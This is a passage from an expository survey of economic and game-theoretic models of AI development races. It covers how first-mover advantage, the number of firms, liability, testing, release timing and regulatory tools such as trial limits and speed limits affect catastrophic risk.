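In a race, most of the gain goes to the firm that finishes first, whereas firms that compete for customers can usually each keep part of the market. A firm in a race that spends an extra month on testing may therefore lose nearly everything. The extra gain from finishing first is called a first-mover advantage. Several models of AI development assume that this advantage is very large, because the first firm with a sufficiently powerful system might be able to stay ahead permanently.

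### A leader and a follower

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI, and much of the later work builds on this model. Each team has a capability, which reflects its talent and resources, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score finishes first. If the winner's safety is s, its system works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

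Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster leaves every team with 0. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is the teams' enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins when enmity is 0, but thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when enmity is 1.

Take two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. If the follower accepts defeat, it gets (1 − e)s. To win, it needs the higher score, and because its capability is lower by Δ, it must set its own safety just below s − Δ. Winning that way is worth about s − Δ. The follower therefore stays behind as long as

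(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ,

which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader's own payoff is s, so it takes as many precautions as it can without provoking the follower:

s = Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is above 1.

This matches Armstrong and colleagues' formula. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the leader's safety is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80 percent. At an enmity of 0.5, safety is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent. At an enmity of 0.2 or below, the leader can choose full safety because the follower no longer cares enough about winning to take the risk.

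Both teams are worse off for racing when enmity is 0.5. The leader gets 0.4 and the follower 0.2, whereas they would get 1 and 0.5 if they could agree on full safety.

The formula gives the safest of several equilibria. If the follower cuts its safety further than it needs to, the leader has to cut its own to stay ahead, and neither then gains by changing alone. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level in equilibrium can be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.4. Armstrong and colleagues use the top of this range, which is where two teams would stop if they started at full safety and undercut each other in small steps.

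### More teams and more information

More teams make a close race more likely. Armstrong and colleagues treat each team's capability as a random draw between 0 and μ. A high μ means that capability matters much more than risk-taking in deciding who wins. With n teams, the average gap between the best two is μ/(n + 1). If capabilities are known and μ is no larger than e, the average chance of disaster is therefore

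1 − μ/(e(n + 1)).

With μ and e both equal to 1, it is 67 percent for two teams and 83 percent for five.

Information about capabilities can also raise the risk. Suppose none of n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and each win is worth s × e more to it than a rival's win. But it also bears the extra risk ε whenever it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. The two effects balance when s = μ/(en). If n = 2, μ = 2 and e = 1, each team chooses full safety (s = 1).

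The table applies the formulas from Armstrong and colleagues to all three cases.

| Race | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, μ = 2, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If all capabilities are known, the leader takes risks when the runner-up is close behind, however strong both are. Races in which all capabilities are known are usually more dangerous, but the last row is an exception, with low enmity and capability mattering little.

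Adding teams can reduce the risk when each team knows only its own capability. With μ = 5 and e = 0.5, the chance of disaster falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five, because a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. Still, Armstrong and colleagues generally favour mergers, shared technology and more trust between teams. They add that secrecy can hinder the trust that an agreement needs.

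The harm from information depends on the extreme assumption that the team with the higher score always wins, however small its lead. Emery, Park and Trager (2022), in *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, let luck affect the outcome. They call a race decisive if a small lead makes victory much more likely. With a logistic curve, for example, a team that is ahead by 0.1 might win 62 percent of the time in a less decisive race and 99 percent of the time in a very decisive one.

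In a two-team model, more decisive races are at least as dangerous as less decisive ones for most parameter values. When capabilities are revealed, teams that are far apart compete less, but teams that are close cut corners on safety. The second effect is larger only in highly decisive races, so revealing capabilities makes other races safer. Whether it would make an AI race safer depends on how reliably a small technical lead turns into a lasting win, which nobody has measured.

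Knowing that a rival is far behind doesn't guarantee restraint either. Emery and colleagues say the United States took risks in building the first atomic bomb partly because it was uncertain about Germany's progress. But they also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after it was clear that Germany would lose the war.

Armstrong and colleagues assume that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery and colleagues let the loser's safety also affect the risk of disaster, and that risk grows as the loser's safety matters more. Losers tend to be the weaker teams, which skimp more on safety. Each team also has less reason to be careful when overall safety depends partly on the other team.

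### Splitting resources between speed and safety

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental tasks at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of being first, while safety delays AGI but lowers the chance of "doom", a disaster that hurts every firm.

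When the same total resources are divided among more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous. Firms expect to gain from AGI if there are fewer of them than a critical number, but above that number they keep racing even though AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI forward, but it makes AGI safer below the critical number and more dangerous above it.

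A simple race with invented numbers reproduces these results. Each of n firms has resources r and puts a share a of them into speed. The firm reaches AGI at a rate of r × a per year, and its AGI causes a disaster with probability a. The prize is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster costs every firm 1, and firms discount the future at a yearly rate ρ. Firm i's expected payoff is

[r·aᵢ(1 − aᵢ) − the sum of r·aⱼ² over all firms] / [ρ + the sum of r·aⱼ over all firms].

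The first term in the numerator is the firm's chance of a safe win, and the second is the damage it suffers from a disaster at any firm, including itself. The denominator accounts for how long everyone waits. If each firm chooses its best share and all choose alike, then

(ρ/r)(1 − 4a) + a[(n − 1) − (3n − 1)a] = 0.

In the table, ρ is 5 percent and total resources are 1, so AGI would take one year on average if all resources went into speed. In the third column, every firm has ten times the resources.

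| Firms | Risk with a fixed total | Risk with ten times as much per firm | Average value of AGI to a firm, fixed total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.6% | 4.5% | +0.77 |
| 2 | 21.4% | 20.2% | +0.18 |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0 |
| 5 | 27.8% | 28.5% | −0.13 |
| 10 | 29.9% | 30.9% | −0.23 |

The critical number of firms here is three. With one or two firms, each expects AGI to make it better off and wants it sooner because it discounts the future. Extra resources bring AGI closer anyway, so the firm is less hurried and more willing to spend resources on safety. With five or ten firms, each expects to lose from AGI and would like to postpone it. Extra resources shorten the delay a firm can achieve by holding back, so it holds back less.

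With five firms, each would be better off if nobody built AGI. But a firm that dropped out while the others carried on as before would lose an average of 0.28 when one of them succeeded, compared with 0.13 if it stayed in. Dziuda explains in an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of the three researchers work, that a disaster would hurt a firm whether or not it had taken part, so the firm may as well try to win.

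This helps explain why a developer might warn about AI, ask for rules and keep racing. *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reported one such appeal in September 2026. The race model shows only that such an appeal can be sincere. A developer could also want rules for less admirable reasons, for example because they would burden its competitors more.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues draw several conclusions for policy, each of which holds only under some conditions:

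- Reducing the number of firms lowers the risk.
- Limits on computing power or other resources can help or hurt. With few firms, extra resources may make AGI safer, so Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.
- A firm that can credibly commit to going slower may lead its rivals to slow down too.
- A public AGI project that puts safety before speed can offer a safer route to AGI and make private firms more cautious.

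In the simple race above, the number of firms affects the risk much more than their resources do, except when there is only one firm. Going from five firms to two lowers the risk by 6.4 percentage points, while multiplying resources by ten changes it by about 1 point with either number of firms. These effects would be larger or smaller with other numbers. The comparison also leaves out the other drawbacks of having one or two firms control a very powerful technology.

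### The price of computing power

Developers can also buy more resources instead of dividing up a fixed amount. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask what happens to safety when computing power becomes more expensive. Each firm buys computing power and splits it between performance and safety. Its performance is

p = B·Xₚ^β,

where Xₚ is the computing power it spends on performance. Its safety is

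s = A·Xₛ^α·p^(−θ),

where Xₛ is the computing power it spends on safety. The constants A and B measure how productive each kind of spending is. A firm's chance of winning is its share of all firms' performance, and s is the odds that it avoids causing a disaster. An s of 9, for instance, means odds of 9 to 1, or a 10 percent risk.

The exponent θ measures how much harder it is to make a more capable system safe. If a firm doubles its spending on both safety and performance, its safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5, each kind of work improves with the square root of computing power. For a firm that starts with a 10 percent risk, doubling both kinds of spending then lowers the risk to 8.5 percent if θ is 0.5. It raises the risk to 13.6 percent if θ is 2, because the added performance reduces safety by more than the added safety spending increases it.

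For identical firms, Jensen and colleagues find that more expensive computing power makes a disaster less likely only if θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. If θ is smaller, a tax on computing power would make AI more dangerous. They assume that safety improves with computing power as a power law, based on a few safety benchmarks. Nobody has a reliable estimate of θ for catastrophic risks.

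Limiting resources could backfire, depending on the technology (Jensen and colleagues) and on whether the firms expect to gain from AGI (Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues). A government that wanted to reduce risk by limiting computing power would have to judge both correctly.

Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy to a single firm can make a disaster as unlikely as desired, because the firm gets so far ahead that it can spend freely on safety. A smaller subsidy can increase the risk by giving the firm just enough to compete harder. When performance and safety conflict strongly, subsidising the more productive firm is usually better, because helping the weaker one would narrow the gap between them.

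Jensen and colleagues call a firm safety-conscious if it believes that safety is hard to achieve. In their model, subsidising a firm that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually makes a disaster less likely, but subsidising one that is only slightly more safety-conscious often makes a disaster more likely. Firms in the model can't enter or leave the race, so the results don't cover a subsidy that drives a competitor out of business.

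### A disaster that every firm shares

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that a larger possible disaster may not make firms more cautious. Tan models two players who decide when to deploy AGI. If it fails, both suffer equally, whichever of them deployed it.

A stripped-down version shows why the size of the disaster drops out. Suppose a deployment causes a disaster with probability p, which costs each firm D. A success is worth V to the firm that deploys first and S to the other. If a firm is sure that its rival will deploy should it wait, its choices are worth

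deploy: (1 − p)V − pD

wait: (1 − p)S − pD.

Deploying is worth (1 − p)(V − S) more than waiting, regardless of D. With p = 50 percent, V = 100, S = 0 and D = 1,000, deploying is worth −450 and waiting is worth −500. The firm therefore deploys, although both firms would be far better off if neither deployed.

Tan calls the conditions in which firms deploy despite a negative expected value the "suicide region". The region grows with D, the severity of the disaster, because a worse disaster makes more deployments harmful without making firms less eager to deploy. Tan also expects that smaller disasters would not slow the race, because they leave the winner's prize intact.

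The argument depends heavily on the rival deploying anyway. If one firm's restraint has some effect on the other, the size of the disaster matters again. Suppose there is some chance that if one firm waits, the other will too, and both then get 0. In the example, waiting is the better choice if that chance is above 10 percent. If D is 10,000 instead of 1,000, a chance above 1 percent is enough.

Tan contrasts the result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which two players decide whether to cooperate before a race begins. In their model, cooperation can last if the harm from a disaster exceeds the first-mover advantage. Tan's players are already racing and expect their opponent to accelerate. The two models differ mainly in whether a developer can still influence what its rival does, which may depend on whether the rivals are, say, two companies in the same country or two hostile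 governments.

The cancellation also requires the risk to be the same whichever firm deploys. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's own precautions affect the chance of disaster, so the team has some reason to be careful even while racing. A firm that thinks it is safer than its rival can also see deployment as a way to prevent a worse outcome. If several firms believe this about themselves, the belief encourages a race.

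Making the firm that causes a disaster liable for it would restore the difference between deploying and waiting. In the example, a firm that had to pay 2D, the amount Tan proposes, would deploy only if (1 − p)V exceeded 2pD, which is also the condition for deployment to benefit the two firms together. A large enough disaster might leave no court to collect the payment. Tan answers that the threat still deters, because a firm can't know in advance whether the courts would survive a failure. This is right, but the threat deters only up to the value of what the firm owns.

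### Sharing the prize

Tan's other remedy is to share the prize, because a firm gains nothing by deploying first if V and S are equal. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) use Armstrong and colleagues' model to work out the effect of sharing. Under a windfall clause, firms promise in advance to donate much of any extremely large profits from AI to good causes.

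Suppose the winner donates a share τ of the prize. The effect depends on what the firms think of the causes, which Bova and colleagues measure with a "donation enmity" w. At 0, a firm values a donation as much as winning the money itself, and at 1 it thinks the donation is as bad as a disaster. The enmity between the firms is then multiplied by

(1 − τ)/(1 − τw).

Without a pledge, the leader with an advantage of 0.2 and an enmity of 1 had a safety of 0.2. If the firms pledge 80 percent of the prize and w is 0.4, their effective enmity falls to 0.29 and the leader's safety rises to 0.68. Its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.46, even though it gives most of the prize away, because it is much more likely to have a prize at all. If w were 1, the pledge would leave the leader's safety at 0.2 and cut its expected payoff to 0.04.

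Bova and colleagues find that firms gain most from such a clause when the race is most dangerous. They suggest that it take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up profits alone. A winner powerful enough to obstruct the courts might still break the clause. It would then fail in the case where it matters most, and rivals who foresaw this would race as hard as before.

### Racing without external harm

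In these models, a disaster hurts all the competitors. Allan Dafoe, an AI governance researcher, disagreed with a critic in an online forum over whether a race would reduce safety even if each developer's risks fell only on itself and its customers. Dafoe had written that intense competition pushes decision-makers to cut corners whenever safety conflicts with performance. The critic objected that buyers of cars and baby products pay extra for safety, and that competition reduces safety too much only when third parties bear the harm. The critic argued that AI safety would not be a big problem if AGI could kill only its developers and their customers.

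Dafoe replied that the safety at issue was the developer's own, and perhaps the world's, not that of consumers choosing between products. A developer may accept more danger to itself for a better chance of winning. Each developer's effort also lowers the others' chance of winning, so together they put too much into the race even if outsiders are safe.

In one example, two firms compete for a $100 million prize. If both are careful or both are hasty, each has a 50 percent chance of winning. If only one is hasty, its chance is 90 percent. Haste costs a firm an average of $20 million in accidents that harm nobody else.

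| | The rival is careful | The rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A careful firm expects | $50 million | $10 million |
| A hasty firm expects | $70 million | $30 million |

Each firm does better by being hasty, whatever its rival does, so both are hasty and each expects $30 million instead of the $50 million it would expect if both were careful. Dafoe is therefore right that a race to the bottom doesn't require external harm. The car buyers the critic mentions matter only if they decide which firm wins. If customers refused to buy from a hasty firm, haste would not raise its chance of winning, and both firms would be careful.

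The critic's point about how much the race matters is stronger. In the example, rushing costs the two firms $40 million in total, a loss they and their investors would bear. Dafoe agreed that a race can become much worse if it also endangers others.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to measure how much of the danger comes from the prize. In one scenario, three AI developers race partly to win and partly because each bears only a share of the hazard that its speed creates for all three. Gan compares the risk of catastrophe when they race with the risk under a common rule on speed. The contest for the prize accounts for 65 percent of the difference if racing carries a 75 percent risk, and 44 percent if it carries a 25 percent risk. Both shares are averages, because they depend on which cause Gan removes first.

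Both shares are less informative than they look. Gan assumes how fast the developers race, then sets the strength of the contest so that the model produces that speed. This attributes to the contest any racing that the other causes don't explain. The comparison also leaves out harm to people outside the three companies, who were the critic's main concern.

### One winner, fixed resources and slower safety

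The assumption that only one firm can win contributes more to a race than any other assumption. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a lead of 0.2 is enough for full safety if coming second is worth at least 80 percent as much as winning. Several developers now sell competing AI models, so finishing first with a new model has not shut the others out. The first firm to build a system that could speed up its own development might be able to shut them out.

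Firms respond to what they expect to win, so a prize can cause a race even if it isn't real. Trout argues for treating the leaders of AI companies as rational people who believe that the first to build AGI will in effect decide humanity's future. If they do believe this, they may race hard for a lead that turns out to be temporary.

A firm with fixed resources must give up some speed to gain safety. A developer that can raise more money may be able to increase both, and Jensen and colleagues show that its product could then become safer or more dangerous. Fixed resources also affect the case for mergers. When a firm leaves the race in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, the remaining firms take over its computing power and staff. If those resources left the industry instead, AGI would also arrive later.

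Only some safety work involves a trade-off with speed. Trout points out that safety is often hard to separate from product quality, and expects fierce competition to make firms invest considerably in preventing many kinds of accident. For example, a self-driving car that crashes often will not sell, however fast it is. In the model of Jensen and colleagues, such cases correspond to a low or negative θ.

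Dafoe suggests using "safety" to mean only the safety work that doesn't help a firm compete. A race pushes firms to do less of this work. A developer could then increase its total safety spending every year, mostly to fix faults that customers notice, while cutting precautions against catastrophe. Trout sees signs of this in reports that leading developers have rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities.

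Firms in these models also know how much a given precaution lowers the risk. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies firms that learn this only after a product is released. It finds that a first-mover advantage can lead firms to release too early, but that a firm may also wait to learn from a rival's release.

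## Testing or releasing when safety is unknown

A developer can finish a model without knowing whether it is safe. It can then release the model, test it further or abandon it. OpenAI faced this choice with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 and held the model back. A developer could also look for a safer design, which is a separate research problem. Economists who study the timing of release mostly treat the product as fixed, so in their models the firm can learn more about the product but can't make it safer.

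### Release, test or abandon

Choi and colleagues start with a single firm and two periods. A safe product earns the same profit in every period it is on sale. An unsafe product causes a disaster in its first period on the market, after which the firm pays damages and withdraws it. The firm can release the product at once, or spend the first period testing it and then decide whether to release it. The test never fails a safe product, but it misses some unsafe ones.

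Let q be the chance that the product is unsafe and t the share of unsafe products that the test catches. L is the firm's liability for a disaster, as a multiple of one period's profit. If both periods count equally, the firm's choices are worth

release now: 2(1 − q) − qL

test first: (1 − q) − q(1 − t)L.

Testing gives up one period's profit from a safe product. In return, the firm avoids the liability whenever the test catches a fault.

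Suppose a safe product earns $100 million per period, a disaster costs the firm $400 million (so L is 4), and the test catches 80 percent of unsafe products. In units of $100 million, releasing is then worth 2 − 6q and testing is worth 1 − 1.8q. The firm does best to release at once if q is below about 24 percent, test first if q is between 24 and 56 percent, and abandon the product if q is above 56 percent.

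| Chance that the product is unsafe | Release now | Test first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $140 million | $82 million | Release |
| 22% | $68 million | $60 million | Release |
| 40% | −$40 million | $28 million | Test |
| 60% | −$160 million | −$8 million | Abandon |

At 22 percent, the firm expects to lose $10 million in the first period. It releases the product anyway, in effect testing it on the public, because a period on the market shows for certain whether the product is safe, and a safe product keeps earning money after that.

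A weak test may not be worth running. In this example, a test that catches fewer than half of unsafe products is never worth a one-period delay. The firm instead releases the product immediately if q is below a third and otherwise abandons it.

Early release is attractive partly because the firm can withdraw a product that turns out to be unsafe. If it couldn't withdraw the product, and the harm recurred in the second period, the firm with the 80 percent test would release immediately only if q were below 12 percent.

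### Liability below the full harm

Society faces the same choice as the firm, but with different stakes. Let C be the benefit of a safe product to consumers, beyond what they pay for it, and D the total harm from a disaster, both as multiples of the firm's profit. For society, releasing now is worth

2(1 − q)(1 + C) − qD.

Dividing this by 1 + C gives the firm's own formula, with D/(1 + C) in place of L. The same is true of testing first. The firm therefore makes the choice that is best for society, whatever the value of q, if its liability is

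L = D/(1 + C).

In the example, suppose consumers gain $200 million per period from a safe product (C = 2) and a disaster does $1.2 billion of harm (D = 12). The right liability is then $400 million, a third of the harm, because the firm receives only a third of the benefit. If the firm had to pay the full $1.2 billion, it would abandon any product with more than a 29 percent chance of being unsafe, even though society would gain from testing products with up to a 56 percent chance.

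This seems to contradict the usual case for making firms pay for all the harm they cause, because Choi and colleagues let the firm choose only when to release, not how much to spend on safety. In the benchmark example at the start, a firm that counted a third of the harm would spend $12 million on safety instead of $23 million, and leave three times the risk. Lower liability can thus improve the timing of a release while making the product more dangerous. Full liability with a subsidy equal to the consumers' benefit would give the firm the right incentive for both decisions, but governments would have to fund the subsidy. Neither lower liability nor full liability with a subsidy works if the damages exceed what the firm owns.

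### A rival with a similar product

Choi and colleagues then add a second firm. If both firms release together, they share the market equally. If one releases first and its product is safe, it keeps more than half the market after the other arrives. Choi and colleagues suggest several reasons for this advantage: the first firm collects data from users, it may use its own model to build the next one, and its customers find it hard to switch.

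Suppose each product has a 25 percent chance of being unsafe, a disaster again costs $400 million, and the test is perfect. The first firm to release keeps 85 percent of the market. The table shows what a firm expects to earn if the two products are unrelated, and if they are so similar that either both are safe or neither is.

| What the firms do in the first period | Unrelated products | Identical products |
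|---|---|---|
| Both release | $34 million each | $25 million each |
| Both test | $47 million each | $38 million each |
| One releases while its rival tests | $42 million for the one that releases | $39 million for the one that releases |
| One tests while its rival releases | $27 million for the one that tests | $11 million for the one that tests |

When the products are identical, each firm earns more by releasing than by testing, whatever its rival does. The result is a race to the bottom in which both firms release and earn $25 million each, although each would earn $38 million if both tested.

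Similarity between products makes the race worse because a lead is valuable only if the rival also has a safe product to sell. Both products are safe 75 percent of the time if they are identical and 56 percent of the time if they are unrelated. AI developers use similar methods, and many products build on the same few models, so their risks are probably closer to those of identical products.

With unrelated products, each firm does better by matching its rival, so both firms testing and both firms releasing are equilibria. A firm may therefore release only because it expects the other to, which Choi and colleagues call a race driven by fear of missing out. A rival's release also reduces the expected loss from releasing early. A firm that releases alone expects to lose $25 million in the first period, but two firms that release together split the market and the loss. Unlike the race between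 identical products, this one would end if each firm became confident that the other would test.

Higher liability can also stop a race. If the firms' products are identical, raising liability from $400 million to just over $510 million would make testing the better choice for each firm, whatever its rival did. But the same increase would make firms abandon some worthwhile products for which no perfect test exists.

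### Each firm waits for the other

Competition can also make early release too rare. If the products are similar, a firm can let its rival release first and learn from what happens. Suppose two identical products have a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, tests catch 70 percent of unsafe products, and the first firm to release keeps only 55 percent of the market. A firm that releases alone expects to lose $11.5 million, while its rival expects to gain $31.5 million by waiting. If both test, each expects to gain $4.4 million. Neither firm will release first, although an early release by one of them would raise their combined expected gain from $8.8 million to $20 million.

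Testing earns the firms so little because they keep their results private. An unsafe product reaches the market if either firm's test misses the fault, which happens 51 percent of the time. If the firms shared their results and released only when neither test found a fault, this would fall to 9 percent, and together they would expect to earn $59 million. They would then not need to experiment on the public. These figures depend on the two tests failing independently, but developers who test in similar ways would probably miss many of the same faults.

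Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of being unsafe rises, the danger shifts from a race to mutual waiting, and then both problems disappear because no firm wants to release early. In one set of calculations, the liability equals one period's profit. If each product has a 60 percent chance of being unsafe, a race can develop when the first firm keeps more than 75 percent of the market, and mutual waiting can develop when it keeps less. If the chance of being unsafe is above about 73 percent, the firms test whether or not they compete.

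Better tests don't always reduce the gap between what firms do and what would be best for them jointly. When tests are poor, releasing early may be best for both firms. A somewhat better test makes waiting best for the two together, but each may still be unwilling to let the other go first. A gap then opens even though the firms are no more reckless than before, because competition keeps them from choosing the better option.

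Mutual waiting hurts the firms but may benefit society. In the example with the 70 percent test, society would also prefer an early release if liability followed the rule L = D/(1 + C). If the harm were more than 19 percent above the amount that rule implies, society would prefer both firms to test. Choi and colleagues find that no firm should release early if the disaster is large enough and the two periods count about equally.

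If the second period counts for much more than the first, their formulas can favour early release even when the disaster is very large, because a disaster in the first period has less weight than the same disaster later. That weighting is reasonable for a fault that does a little damage every day until the firm withdraws the product, but it makes little sense for a catastrophe that would do all its damage at once.

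To prevent races, Choi and colleagues recommend reducing the first-mover advantage and encouraging more varied technology, for example by supporting models that anyone can download. Such models give customers an alternative to the leader's product. But they could make products more alike if many firms build on the same one, and nobody can recall a model once people have copied it. Choi and colleagues add that governments may have few ways to change these conditions, in which case direct regulation of risky releases may be justified.

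### Developers who are more optimistic than regulators

So far, we have assumed that everyone agrees on how likely the product is to be unsafe. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study a developer that is more optimistic about safety than the regulator. Suppose a product is worth $100 million to its users, and the developer collects all of that value. The product might also do $500 million of harm to outsiders. The regulator puts the chance of harm at 30 percent and expects $150 million of harm, so it wants to keep the product off the market. The developer puts the chance at 10 percent. Even if it is fully liable, it expects to pay only $50 million, so it releases the product.

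A tax of $150 million, charged in advance, would stop the release. But Guerreiro and colleagues show that such taxes can still lead developers to run trials that are too large. A trial with more users is more likely to give a clear answer, but it also exposes more people to possible harm. Suppose that adding users makes a clear answer 1 percentage point more likely, at a net expected cost of $800,000, which the tax makes the developer pay. The regulator believes there is a 70 percent chance that a clear answer will be favorable and lead to a product worth $100 million. It therefore values the extra point at $700,000 and would not add the users. The developer puts the chance at 90 percent and values the point at $900,000, so it adds them.

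A regulator could in principle adjust the tax to offset the developer's optimism, much as Franzoni's higher damages would. But the regulator would have to know how optimistic the developer is, and a developer that wanted a lower tax would pretend to be less optimistic than it is.

Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend regulating in two steps:

1. The regulator either allows immediate release or requires a trial, and sets the largest number of users who may take part.
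2. After the trial, the regulator approves the product or orders the developer to withdraw it.

Every developer in the model wants a trial at least as large as the one the regulator wants, so a limit on trial size produces the right trial in every case. The regulator doesn't need to know what the developer believes to set this limit. The limit also works when a developer could not afford to pay for the harm, since it doesn't rely on payments afterwards.

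Regulators already use similar methods elsewhere. In 2015 the UK's Financial Conduct Authority began letting firms test new financial products on limited groups of customers, and more than 50 financial regulators have since adopted the approach. Pilot programmes for self-driving cars restrict where and under what conditions companies may test them.

The case for this policy depends on whose estimate of the risk is better. Guerreiro and colleagues measure the benefit to society using the regulator's beliefs and treat the developer's lower estimate as optimism. But a developer might be less worried because it knows its product better, and the regulator would then block products worth releasing. A trial settles some of these disagreements if the regulator sees the real results and the harm appears quickly enough.

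Approval also leaves the developer to decide what kind of product to build. In an earlier version of the paper, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) let the developer choose how far to depart from existing technology, and the risks of more novel systems are more uncertain. Testing and approval then no longer guarantee the best outcome. A regulator that approves any product with more expected benefit than harm may have to accept a very novel system that only just passes, even if a less novel one would have been better for society.

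A fixed waiting period is a poor substitute for a decision based on results. Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, considers firms that must announce a model, stop improving it and then wait before they can release it. Suppose competition would lead them to release after 12 months of development. If the government imposes a three-month wait, they announce after nine months and still release after 12, with a less developed and more dangerous model. Qi finds that a minimum standard avoids this problem. The paper is marked as preliminary, and its result on waiting periods assumes that firms can't improve the model during the wait and that nobody learns anything from the review. It therefore doesn't apply to a review that finds faults and can block the release.

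### Learning from use and learning from time

Guerreiro and colleagues quote Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying that the only way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". Whether this is a good reason to release early depends on how people find out about harm and whether they can undo it.

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) argue for delay in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*. In their model, society learns about the risks as time passes, whether or not anyone uses the technology, and may be unable to abandon it once it has spread. The best path is gradual adoption, which typically starts slowly and then speeds up. Firms that ignore part of the harm do not follow this path. A rule that treats every sector alike helps, but is generally not enough to correct their choices.

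Acemoglu and Lensman also find that if the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly. In a simple example, a technology brings a benefit of 1 in the first period and has a 10 percent chance of also doing damage of 5. Adoption is irreversible, but waiting one period reveals whether the technology is harmful. If productivity stays the same, adopting at once is worth 0.5 in each period, or 1 in total, while waiting is worth 0.9. If the benefit and the damage both double in the second period, adopting at once is worth 1.5 and waiting is worth 1.8. Growth makes the first period a smaller part of the total, so waiting gives up relatively little and avoids a larger loss.

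Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, replies that people may learn about some harms only by using AI. In Gans's model, the chance of discovering a harm in the first period equals the share of potential users who have adopted the technology, so discovery is certain if everyone uses it. The table applies Gans's payoffs to a technology with a benefit of 1 and possible damage of 5 in each of two equally important periods. The figures are calculated directly from the payoffs because some of the thresholds printed in the 2024 draft contain algebraic errors. The last row assumes that a laboratory can determine for certain after one period whether the technology is harmful.

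| How people learn about the harm | If they can reverse adoption | If they can't reverse adoption |
|---|---|---|
| They learn nothing in time | Adopt fully if the chance of harm is below 20% | Adopt fully below 20% |
| By using the technology | Adopt fully below 33% | Adopt fully below 11%, and partly up to about 23% |
| From the laboratory | Adopt fully below 20%, otherwise wait for the result | Adopt fully below 11%, otherwise wait for the result |

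Learning from use clearly favours early adoption only if people can reverse it. At a 30 percent chance of harm, reversible adoption brings an expected loss of 0.5 in the first period, but the 70 percent chance of continuing with a safe technology is worth 0.7. If adoption is irreversible, learning from use makes optimists more cautious and pessimists less so. Society should start with about 71 percent of possible users instead of all at a 15 percent chance of harm, and with about 44 percent instead of none at a 22 percent chance.

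Both kinds of learning occur with AI. Gans expects laboratory tests to work best when a product behaves similarly in the laboratory and in real life, as many drugs and building materials do. They work less well when the harm depends on how people change their behaviour. For example, a social media algorithm could seem harmless in a short test and still have broad effects once millions of people use it. A model's ability to help with a cyberattack seems easier to test in a laboratory, since testers can ask it to attack a computer they control.

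Gans mainly considers harms such as job losses, misinformation and weaker cybersecurity, which people could observe and partly correct. The argument doesn't extend well to a catastrophe, because the first clear evidence from use might be the catastrophe itself. Gans also finds that when adoption is reversible, preparing to limit the damage weakens the case for adopting early to learn, because society has less to lose from not knowing.

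Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, combine learning from use with learning from time. In their model, a firm can expand a technology but never shrink it. The firm either cares less about harm or gains more from success than society does, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. They recommend that the regulator limit how far the firm may expand in each period and adjust the limit as evidence arrives. To set the limit, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it were in charge. For instance, it might allow 10 million users in the first year, and 100 million in the second if no serious harm had appeared.

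The firm remains free to go more slowly. If a firm that is too willing to take risks still chooses to hold back, it has probably learned something that would worry the regulator too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other policy gives a better worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. They also show that the regulator would have no reason to abandon the policy later. Their result, like Guerreiro and colleagues' case for limiting trial size, requires that firms err towards too much risk, so a speed limit can't help if each firm is waiting for its rival to go first.

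Koh and Sanguanmoo don't say what the limit for AI should be. A 2023 open letter called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. They think this call now looks premature, because stronger systems had not caused significant harm and developers had learned a great deal from building them. The lack of harm is only weak evidence against the proposal, since a precaution against a 10 percent risk will look unnecessary nine times out of ten.

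## Searching for a safe design that may not exist

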